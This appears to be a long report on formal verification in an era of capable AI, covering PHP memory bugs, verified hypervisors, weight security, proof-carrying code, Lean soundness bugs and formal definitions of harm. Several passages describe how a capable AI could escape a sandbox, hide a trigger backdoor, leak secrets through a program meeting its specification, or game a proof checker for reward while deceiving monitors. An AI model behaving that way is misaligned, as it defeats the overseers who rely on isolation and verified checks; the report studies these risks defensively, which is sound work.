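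Concurrency is difficult to verify because parts of a program that run at the same time can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs and Zellic's model leave it out, and *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists it among the main open obstacles. Kaashoek and Zeldovich handled it by recording in the proof which processor core owns each piece of memory or equipment at any moment. When a keystroke arrives, for example, the core that responds receives a token, and only the core holding the token may read the keystroke. Because there is only one token, two cores can never read at once, so the prover can examine each core's instructions as if that core were running alone. The method works, but people had to decide who owns what, even for a kernel of fewer than 7,000 lines.

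Many important programs are far larger than that. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes attempts to verify projects of more than a million lines as high-risk bets. It describes verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a safer but still expensive investment, if there are concrete plans to get people to adopt the verified code.

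## What could verified software protect while AI grows more capable?

Making proofs easier to produce matters for security because AI has made attacks easier too. Most attacks on software exploit a bug, and defenders usually try to find and patch each bug before many attackers know about it. As AI gets better at finding bugs, defenders have less time to patch each one. A proof rules out every bug of a certain kind in the code it covers, including bugs nobody has found. If a program provably has no memory errors, even a far more capable AI will not find one. An attacker can still target anything the proof assumes or leaves out.

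### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, either could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both were memory errors. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment left half-initialised data that PHP later treated as valid. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

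A developer had noticed signs of the first problem in 2024. Nobody could show how to exploit it at the time, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The fix took another ten weeks. The developers gave it to the largest web hosts in advance, but the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online two days before the planned release.

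Attackers had already started, with the first attempts on 17 October, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes 24 compromised firewalls. But the mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this to the secrecy before the release and the difficulty of exploiting the two bugs. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. If Whittaker is right about why the damage was limited, the next flaw could do more harm, because it may be easier to exploit.

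An attempt to prove PHP memory-safe would have failed at the faulty code, even if no one could think of an attack. That might have made the repair more urgent in 2024. But the attempt would have exposed the fault only if the system model allowed for running out of memory, and some verified systems have assumed that this never happens. It also wouldn't have settled which of the unattractive repairs to choose.

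### Common libraries and critical infrastructure

Memory safety is the most useful property to prove about a library that reads untrusted data. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Software that controls access needs further guarantees, such as that nobody can skip the login or impersonate someone else. Formal verification has found such errors before they could do harm. In a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web connections, it uncovered an attack that let an adversary pose as a client.

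Several cryptographic components have been verified besides the libraries and the Signal code that AI systems verified in 2026. Firefox has adopted code from HACL*, a verified cryptography library. Another project, described in *Formally verified AES-XTS*, contributed an encryption routine to Amazon's library s2n-bignum. The routine handles inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes and processes five blocks at once for speed. This made the code too complicated to check reliably by reading, so the team proved it correct in the proof assistant HOL Light.

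Getting people to use verified code is a separate problem. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but few organisations adopted it. Programs written for the popular library OpenSSL would have needed rewriting to use miTLS, because it offers a different set of functions.

The difficulty is greater in power stations, water plants and government offices, whose operators can be reluctant to install even critical patches. Much government and financial software is in COBOL, a language with many incompatible versions. Proving anything about a program requires a mathematical definition of what its language means, and researchers who attempted one in the 1990s estimated that they had covered only "40% of COBOL". For these systems, verifying the network protocols and libraries they share with other systems is more realistic than verifying the old programs.

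Even a perfect library protects only the machines that install it, and many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Verified software also doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password or reaching a control system that somebody has left open to the internet by mistake.

### The isolation layer around an AI

Developers who test a capable AI need to isolate it from other systems. They may run it in a sandbox, which is any environment that restricts what a program can reach. The sandbox may rely on an operating-system kernel, which separates programs, or on a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. All of these are software, and an AI that is good at finding bugs might find one that lets it escape.

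The properties to prove are integrity, meaning that nothing inside one compartment can alter another's private data, and confidentiality, meaning that nothing inside can learn what another contains. Confidentiality is harder to define. The usual definition is noninterference, which Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains with two small machines. Write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell state s from state t. A system satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair of states,

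s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t),

where step(s) is the state after the system's next action.

Suppose machines A and B each have a public number, which an observer can see, and a private number, which is hidden. Both public numbers are 0, so the observer cannot tell the machines apart, but the private number is 0 on A and 1 on B. Each machine then runs a program that sets the public number to 1 if the private number is 1. The observer now sees 0 on A and 1 on B, which reveals both private numbers. The program therefore violates noninterference, even though it never copies the private number directly.

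Amazon has proved a property of this kind for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines in its cloud. Amazon's existing hypervisor was too complicated to verify because it also handled device drivers and business logic, so engineers moved the code that enforces isolation into the engine, a small new component written in Rust. The old hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must send a request to the engine before accessing a customer's data, and the engine checks every request.

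In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle. The total had grown to about 330,000 by the time the engine went into general use in June 2026. Amazon describes the engine as the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. It is always on for customers who use Amazon's newest processors, so it is stronger evidence than a laboratory prototype that verified isolation is practical.

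The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list managing attached devices and handling interrupts among the functions it still has to cover. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would let them check these limits.

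Amazon designed the engine to separate paying customers, and some researchers think that a very capable AI needs stronger isolation. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a design for a hypervisor specifically for AI models that could threaten humanity. They argue that ordinary virtualisation is not enough, because such a model might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it to subvert them later. By their argument, if the verified code had no bugs, an AI would turn to the hardware.

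A side channel leaks information through a physical effect such as timing. Programs on the same computer share parts of the processor, so one program's activity can slow another down and reveal something about its data. A noninterference proof doesn't rule out such leaks if its model leaves out timing. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the isolation on ordinary computers is too weak to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. It shows that suitable hardware can support isolated compartments with verified protection against timing leaks.

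Amazon deals with the problem mainly through design. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that most virtual machines get their own processor cores and never share the small, fast memory caches that most known attacks have targeted. Some still share a larger cache. The design probably removes much of the risk, but it does not prove that nothing leaks.

A faulty chip or a mistake in the settings could also break isolation. For example, if an administrator connects the AI's virtual machine to the internet, a verified hypervisor will allow the connection. Some information must also leave the compartment, because the people running the test have to read what the AI writes. A proof can show that this information leaves only by the permitted route, but not that the people reading it will respond wisely.

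### The systems that hold model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and anyone who alters them can change how it behaves. The developer therefore wants the same two properties with the roles reversed, so that no one else can copy the weights out of the compartment or get in to change them.

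Model weights can be encrypted on disk, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing protects them while they are in use. The processor keeps a virtual machine's memory unreadable even to the hypervisor, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after checking that the machine is running approved software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what this should prevent, including an administrator reading the machine's memory and an intruder copying unencrypted weights from a disk.

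For such a system, engineers would want to prove that the key service releases keys only to approved software and that no other program can read the weights. Some of this work has been done. The verified encryption routine in s2n-bignum could protect stored weights, and *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) covers the technology that the chipmaker AMD uses to protect virtual machines. The paper notes that documentation for such systems describes the protections without formal guarantees. It presents a formal model of AMD's design and verifies properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The proof covers only the modelled design, so a manufacturing fault or a mistake in the actual chip could still expose data.

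Attackers could steal weights in many ways without breaking this software. They could steal the credentials of an employee who is allowed to approve new software, or persuade that employee to approve the wrong program. The key service would then release the key, as specified. Requiring several people to approve each change would help. Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule, but not that the people approving changes are careful.

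A model's weights are stored in a few known places. RAND, a research organisation that earlier published a framework for securing weights, warns that the ideas behind a model are much harder to contain. They are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff.

### When the cryptography turns out to be weak

Many of these protections rely on encryption or digital signatures, and proofs about them are usually conditional. A typical theorem states that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a certain mathematical problem. If an attacker breaks the protocol with probability p, the proof constructs a method that solves the problem with probability at least p/q, where q might be the number of sessions the attacker can observe. If no practical method solves the problem with a probability above d, then

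p ≤ q · d.

For example, if q is 2⁴⁰ and d is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the attacker's chance is at most 2⁻⁶⁰, which is negligible. If somebody then discovers a method that succeeds half the time, d becomes 1/2. The theorem is still true, but its upper bound on p is now 2³⁹, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

The value of d comes from experience. Cryptographers believe a problem is hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it, and AI adds a new kind of capable attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were always in the underlying mathematics, so even a flawless implementation would have them.

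The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Without the names of the affected problems, outsiders cannot tell which security proofs have lost some or all of their force, but they can tell which kinds of proof are safe. A proof that a library never misuses memory still holds, because it does not depend on any cipher being hard to break. A proof that an encryption routine computes the right function also holds, although the function may no longer keep data secret. Proofs of secrecy or authenticity are at risk if they assume that an affected problem is hard. If a proof states this assumption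 explicitly, engineers can search for it and see what they need to replace.

### How verification compares with cheaper defences

Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors without requiring programmers to write a proof, so they are the obvious choice for new software. They do not prevent logic errors, and rewriting old software in them is a large job. PHP's developers struggled even with repairs that would have affected third-party extensions, and a rewrite would affect far more.

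AI bug-finding works on existing code immediately, but it cannot show that no bugs remain. The PHP Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, before Calif and OpenAI sent their reports in August. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one caused by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Bug-finding also creates work. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort them, but a person made every decision.

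Faster patching helps against attackers who learn about a flaw from the patch, but not against those who find it first, as some evidently did with PHP2Shell.

Most organisations should take these measures first, because they cost less and cover far more code. Proof is worth the extra expense for a small component whose failure would expose everything else. A verified hypervisor could have kept an attacker who took over a PHP server out of the other virtual machines on the same computer, though it would not have prevented the takeover itself.

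### Which programs are worth verifying

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, written before the large AI proof projects of autumn 2026, estimates how big a program people could afford to verify. It assumes that the effort grows with the square of the program's size, because limited data from earlier projects suggest that longer specifications need disproportionately long proofs. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of n lines would need

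20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years,

divided by however many times faster AI makes the work. The same analysis suggests five widely used programs as candidates. The formula gives these costs:

| Program | Purpose | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | Person-years with a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 600 | 60 |
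| libcurl | Transfers data over networks | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 |
| KVM | Linux's built-in hypervisor | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones and applications | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 |

The analysis caps effort at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into the Linux kernel. By its formula, that is enough to verify about 190,000 lines of code without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The published limits are lower, at roughly 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million lines. Linux now has about 40 million lines, and by the same formula verifying it would take 128 million person-years, even if seL4 had taken only eight.

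These figures leave out the effort of writing specifications and depend on a single project. The analysis included a forecast that AI would speed up the work by three to ten times over the next few years. The verification of xv6 in 2026 suggests that this forecast was too low. The formula gives nearly nine person-years for a kernel of xv6's size, about 15 times the effort it took, although the comparison with seL4 is rough.

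The assumption about size may also be too pessimistic for programs with well-separated parts, since people can verify each part on its own. Amazon relied on this when it moved the isolation code out of its hypervisor. Firecracker and KVM do similar work for other cloud services, so their developers could look for a small core to separate and verify before anyone tries to verify all 50,000 or 150,000 lines.

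## Can an untrusted AI's work be accepted because it comes with a proof?

In the projects described so far, AI systems mostly proved things about programs that people had written. Some researchers want to let an AI that nobody trusts write the program too, as long as it also supplies a proof that the program meets a specification. People would then run the program because a checker had accepted the proof. This can work for the property in the specification, provided the check is sound. In 2026, people using AI found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems, and Lean's developers responded with much stronger checks.

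### Hard to find, easy to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Finding a proof can therefore take great ingenuity or an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro give the example of the proof assistant Metamath, which has a checker of only 300 lines whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

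Suppose an AI says that 21 is the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. Anyone can confirm that 21 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the AI supplies the numbers −3 and 7, because

(−3) · 1,071 + 7 · 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The two numbers are a certificate, like the one for the sorting problem, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is honest.

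George Necula applied this idea to software in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. It lets a computer safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The stranger sends a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out, from the program itself, what would have to be true for the program to obey the policy. It then checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

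Because the recipient works out the statement to be proved, the stranger cannot substitute an easier one. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the recipient will reject it unless the proof still shows that the altered program is safe. The technique was first used to prove simple properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another.

### The argument for relying only on proof

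Tegmark and Omohundro want every powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code. Their main argument is that however clever an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". A proof checker, unlike a human reviewer, can't be persuaded to approve a dangerous program.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. In practice, though, people can fail to find a proof that exists, or the shortest one may be too long to write down, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that nobody could be sure of this, and that a hostile AI could manufacture evidence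 to make people feel sure.

Their plan is for AI to discover the necessary knowledge, write the code and prove it correct. People would stay in charge of the specification, with AI's help, and AI would never write the proof checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify, so the finished system would usually be ordinary code instead. They argue that networks are good at learning because small adjustments to their numbers gradually improve the result, which does not work with lines of code. Once the learning is over, ordinary code could do the same job just as efficiently. The AI could produce that code by writing down what it has learned, as a physicist turns a feel for falling objects into an equation. Alternatively, a second AI could study the network's internal workings and extract the algorithm, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and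 Omohundro admit that an AI might need human-level intelligence to write down what it has learned, in which case the method could arrive too late.

Proof-writing has advanced a great deal since then. The best result they could cite in 2023 was a system that proved 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to more than 13 million lines. But the large software proofs of that autumn were about conventional programs, and none turned what a neural network had learned into code.

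### Models that prove each answer

An AI does not have to be rewritten as code to prove that its answers are right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, start from a weakness of benchmark scores. If a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, that says little about the particular answer in front of you. They propose training the model to convince a verifier, a fixed program written by people, that each answer is correct. The verifier may ask the model questions before it decides, and this exchange is called an interactive proof. The verifier must have two properties:

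- **Completeness:** some prover can always get the correct answer accepted.
- **Soundness:** no prover, however powerful, can get an incorrect answer accepted with a probability above some small number s.

Let β be the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a typical question. Whenever it accepts, either the answer is correct or the verifier has made a mistake, so

β ≤ (probability that the answer is correct) + s.

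The model is therefore correct with probability at least β − s. Training affects β, but soundness holds for every model, including a hostile one.

The researchers tested this with a small language model that found the largest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Its proof was a pair of multipliers, like −3 and 7 above. A verifier for this problem never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

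| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating proofs, then rewards for accepted ones | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training by imitation alone, the model's answers were nearly always correct, but it could prove them only about three times in five. Anyone who required a proof would therefore have rejected many correct answers. Showing the model the intermediate steps of the calculation closed most of this gap. The model also learned to prove answers that needed more steps than its training examples.

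The training worked in the experiment, but a few lines of ordinary code can produce the same answers and proofs. Each task also needed its own model and its own verifier. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a huge range of mathematical questions, though producing them may take an impractical amount of computing. A question such as whether a business plan is wise has no such proof unless someone first defines "wise" mathematically.

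### What has to be right besides the proof

For programs and theorems, the verifier is usually a proof assistant, which is far more complicated than a check on two multipliers. Lean, for example, lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. If a theorem uses an earlier result with such a gap, the editor still marks the theorem as approved. Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, so listing the theorem's axioms reveals it. An author may have a good reason to add an axiom, such as relying on a published result that is too hard to formalise. But in a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) warns that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Rute also thought at the time that AI might exploit Lean's quirks more often in future.

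The AI must also have proved the theorem people asked for. Lean lets users invent notation and change what the command "theorem" does, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem could state something trivial. Files can also contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that a malicious file could use such a program to tamper with the copy of Lean that is supposed to check it.

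The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval marks in the editor | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof | Earlier results may have gaps |
| List of axioms | Finds those gaps and any added axioms | A program may have slipped in an unchecked theorem |
| lean4checker | Checks the stored proofs again | The author may have changed what the statement means or corrupted the stored files |
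| comparator | Compares the result with a statement that the user wrote | The proof checker or sandbox may have a bug, or the user's statement may be wrong |

With comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, the user writes the theorem statement in a file separate from the AI's work. The tool processes the AI's work in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data that cannot run as a program. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof establishes the user's statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's proof checker. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists what users still have to trust, including the sandbox.

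Comparator cannot check whether the user's statement matches what the user meant. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) shows that a subtly misstated version of a famous conjecture passed all six proof checkers that an online version of comparator runs.

A program can cause harm even when the theorem proved about it is correct. *Who watches the watchers* describes a second fault in the compression program that a tester attacked in April 2026. The post traces it to the part that reads archives, which used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a crafted file could stop the program working. That was an honest mistake, but a hostile AI could deliberately choose the most harmful program that meets the specification. Suppose the specification requires a program to sort products by price but does not say how to order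 products with the same price. The program could leak a secret through the order in which it lists those products, one bit for each pair, and the proof that it sorts correctly would still be valid.

### AI finds bugs in the proof checker

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Machine Logic notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean.

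In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean using the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the proof checker, which comparator prevents. Three days after the fix came out, Ramana Kumar published the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Comparator would not have stopped that disproof if it used only Lean's own checker.

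de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how the trick worked. When the definition of one data type contained another, Lean's checker built a simplified version of the definition and checked that. Parameters that the type did not use disappeared from the simplified version, so the checker never examined them and nonsense could get through. The independent checker nanoda did examine them, but it had an unrelated bug that made it accept this particular piece of nonsense. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and the disproof passed only the older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

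Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit. OpenAI then helped them search for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator if it used only Lean's own checker. AI also helped Trail of Bits find the flaw it exploited in September, while the company was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

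People were directing the AI in these cases, but a model might also learn to exploit such bugs in training. Developers now commonly reward models for answers that an automatic checker accepts, and Lean is an attractive choice of checker. A model that fools Lean gets the same reward as one that proves the theorem. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet on whether this will cause serious trouble within a year. Max, whose background is in cybersecurity and formal methods, bets that a flawed AI-written proof of an important result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean programmers. Max also worries that a model trained to beat both Lean and the systems monitoring it would be good at deceiving people.

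Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, expects AI to find more bugs and use them to cheat, but thinks experts would notice quickly. They can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past one tool usually looks odd in another. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the proof checker. This argument seems persuasive for proofs that attract experts' attention, but most AI-written proofs about software won't attract it.

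### More checkers, and proofs about the checkers

Running several proof checkers forces an attacker to find a bug in each. This defense works best if the developers wrote the checkers independently. The checker lean4lean shared the Collatz bug with Lean because its developers had copied that part of Lean's design.

In October 2026, Lean gained a command that rechecks a proof with the official checker and four others. One of these, con-leche, is the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. No model makes 0 equal to 1, so con-leche cannot accept a proof that 0 equals 1 unless set theory is contradictory.

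A bug in Lean's compiler could still make the running program behave differently from the one in the proof. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

This departs from Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI should never write the proof checker. That is reasonable if the proof about con-leche is sound, but Lean's official checker checked that proof. An AI that knew of another bug in the official checker could, in principle, have used it to certify a faulty replacement. The risk is smaller than for most AI-written proofs, because many people have a reason to examine this one. Verification has also helped directly, since Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that the effort to verify lean4lean had already exposed a soundness bug.

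Size is a more immediate problem. Con-leche can check Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But one project already exceeds 50 million lines, and some proposed libraries would exceed a billion. De Moura says the current way of using outside checkers cannot handle projects that large.

People also have to run the checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported in mid-November that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests on that code. Even a proof that passes these tests may not follow the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found this problem in one of OpenAI's best-known results.

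### Who checks the parts that everyone trusts?

Keles argues that formal verification is hard to verify. Anyone can assess a bug report by running the program and watching it fail. A proof needs no human review, but its trusted base does, and one mistake there can undermine the whole result.

Researchers' reputations used to give some protection against proofs of pointless theorems. Few people doubted that the theorems about seL4 and CompCert were worth proving, because experts had spent years on them and other experts had reviewed the work. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which is far too much for experts to review as carefully.

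One reply is to shrink the trusted base, as the proofs about machine code do by removing the compiler from it. Keles welcomes this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since someone still has to validate the models of the processor and the operating system. Con-leche offers a partial answer for the proof checker, although its own proof depends on another checker. Thousands of projects can share a proof checker or a processor model, so these are worth examining very carefully. Keles's objection is hardest to answer for specifications, because a specification often serves only one program.

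Testing is a poor substitute for proof when the program's author is untrustworthy. An AI could write a program that behaves correctly until it receives a particular 128-bit number. Random tests would almost certainly never hit that number, but requiring a proof would expose the trick if the specification forbade the bad behaviour. It is better to test the specification and the models thoroughly and rely on the proof for the program itself. Keles also wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of a program they have proved and what the proof assumes.

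### Would verified tools be enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that this could not replace work on the safety of AI itself. One reason is that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems for those tasks, with their risks.

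Tegmark and Omohundro answer that ordinary code can do whatever a trained network does. This is trivially true, because a network is already a long list of multiplications and additions that anyone could write out as code, but that code would be no easier to reason about than the network. Their plan works only if the network contains a simpler algorithm, and there may not be one for tasks such as understanding speech.

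The objection is weaker against a more modest plan, in which the AI remains a neural network and people accept only outputs that come with proofs. Claude and AlphaProof Code already work this way when they write proofs about software. The plan covers only outputs that someone can specify, which excludes most advice, conversation and creative work.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI would remain a tool. A short program could repeatedly query the AI for the best next action, expressed as robot commands, then carry out the commands and report what happened. The tool would then be acting as an agent, although nobody had changed it. Tegmark and Omohundro would try to prevent this with hardware that runs only programs with a safety proof. On ordinary hardware, a proof that the tool answers each question correctly would not limit what the robot does.

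## Can what we want be written as a formal specification?

A sound proof checker lets people rely on a proof from an AI they do not trust, but only for the statement somebody chose to prove. Some of what people want from a computer system is easy to state formally, but other wishes, such as that it should never harm anyone, may have no formal statement that everybody would accept. AI systems now write many specifications themselves, and their mistakes in specifications are more dangerous than their mistakes in proofs because a proof checker catches only the latter.

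### From memory errors to harm

Properties get harder to specify as more of the statement depends on human choices:

| Property | Formal statement | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | For every input and every step, the program uses only memory it currently owns | Almost nothing |
| Access control | Whenever user u opens file f, the pair (u, f) is in the policy P | Who may open what |
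| Information flow | s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t) | What each observer may learn |
| Avoiding dangerous states | At every time t, the state s(t) is not in the set D | Which states are dangerous |
| No harm | No agreed statement | What harm is, and compared with what |

One definition of memory safety fits every program in a given language, so software can automatically generate the theorem that a particular program is memory safe. Access control instead needs a policy, and a program that correctly enforces the policy will let a former employee open the payroll file if the policy still allows it.

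The information-flow condition is called noninterference, and Amazon proved a version of it for its isolation engine. Noninterference compares two runs of a system, so watching a single run cannot reveal a violation. It is also too strict for many programs. A login screen, for example, has to reveal whether a guessed password is right, which leaks a little about the password, so somebody must decide how much leakage to allow.

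For a drone, D might contain every position outside a permitted area. Even a specification this simple can fail to capture what people want, as one HACMS aircraft's geofence did. A drone that never takes off avoids D, so the specification must also require some useful work. If the state includes people and weather, the proof also needs a world model, which may be wrong.

Harm is the hardest of these to specify. The specification has to cover bad outcomes that nobody thought to list and compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

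### Two formal definitions of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person affected and choose a default utility d, the level that person could reasonably expect. An action harms the person if both of these hold:

1. The actual outcome has a utility below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

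The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The crash is eight seconds away, but the driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. Let this outcome have a utility of 0.5, while hitting the stationary car has a utility of 0 and escaping unhurt has a utility of 1. Let d be 1.

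The first condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For the second, the definition of causation lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the action. This is needed for cases such as a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack caused his death, even though he would have died anyway. In Bob's case, if we hold fixed the fact that the two cars did not collide and remove only the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused the injury and harmed him. But if the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car, which would have been worse. The harm is therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

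Bob disagrees, saying he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Adding "alert Bob" to the model as a third option, with an outcome of 1, makes the harm strict. The definition shows exactly where the two sides disagree, but it cannot settle whether Bob was a good enough driver.

The default is also open to dispute. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, this plausibly harms the waiter. In much of Europe it does not, although the actions and the money are the same. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it is one for analysing disputes. But to write a specification, somebody has to choose d for everyone the system might affect.

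Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm to expect from an action by comparing it with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

expected harm of a = average of max(0, U₀ − Uₐ).

Here Uₐ is a person's utility after action a, and U₀ is what it would have been after the default action. The formula counts losses but not gains. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Drug 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Drug 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but only drug 2 kills people who would have lived untreated. If the people it kills are typical patients, half of them would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

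The formula captures why doctors prefer drug 1. A trial cannot measure this harm directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The survival rates alone are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either drug. Determining the actual value requires a causal model of how the drugs work.

Beckers and colleagues object to using a default action. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them never counts as causing harm, even when a patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the medicine.

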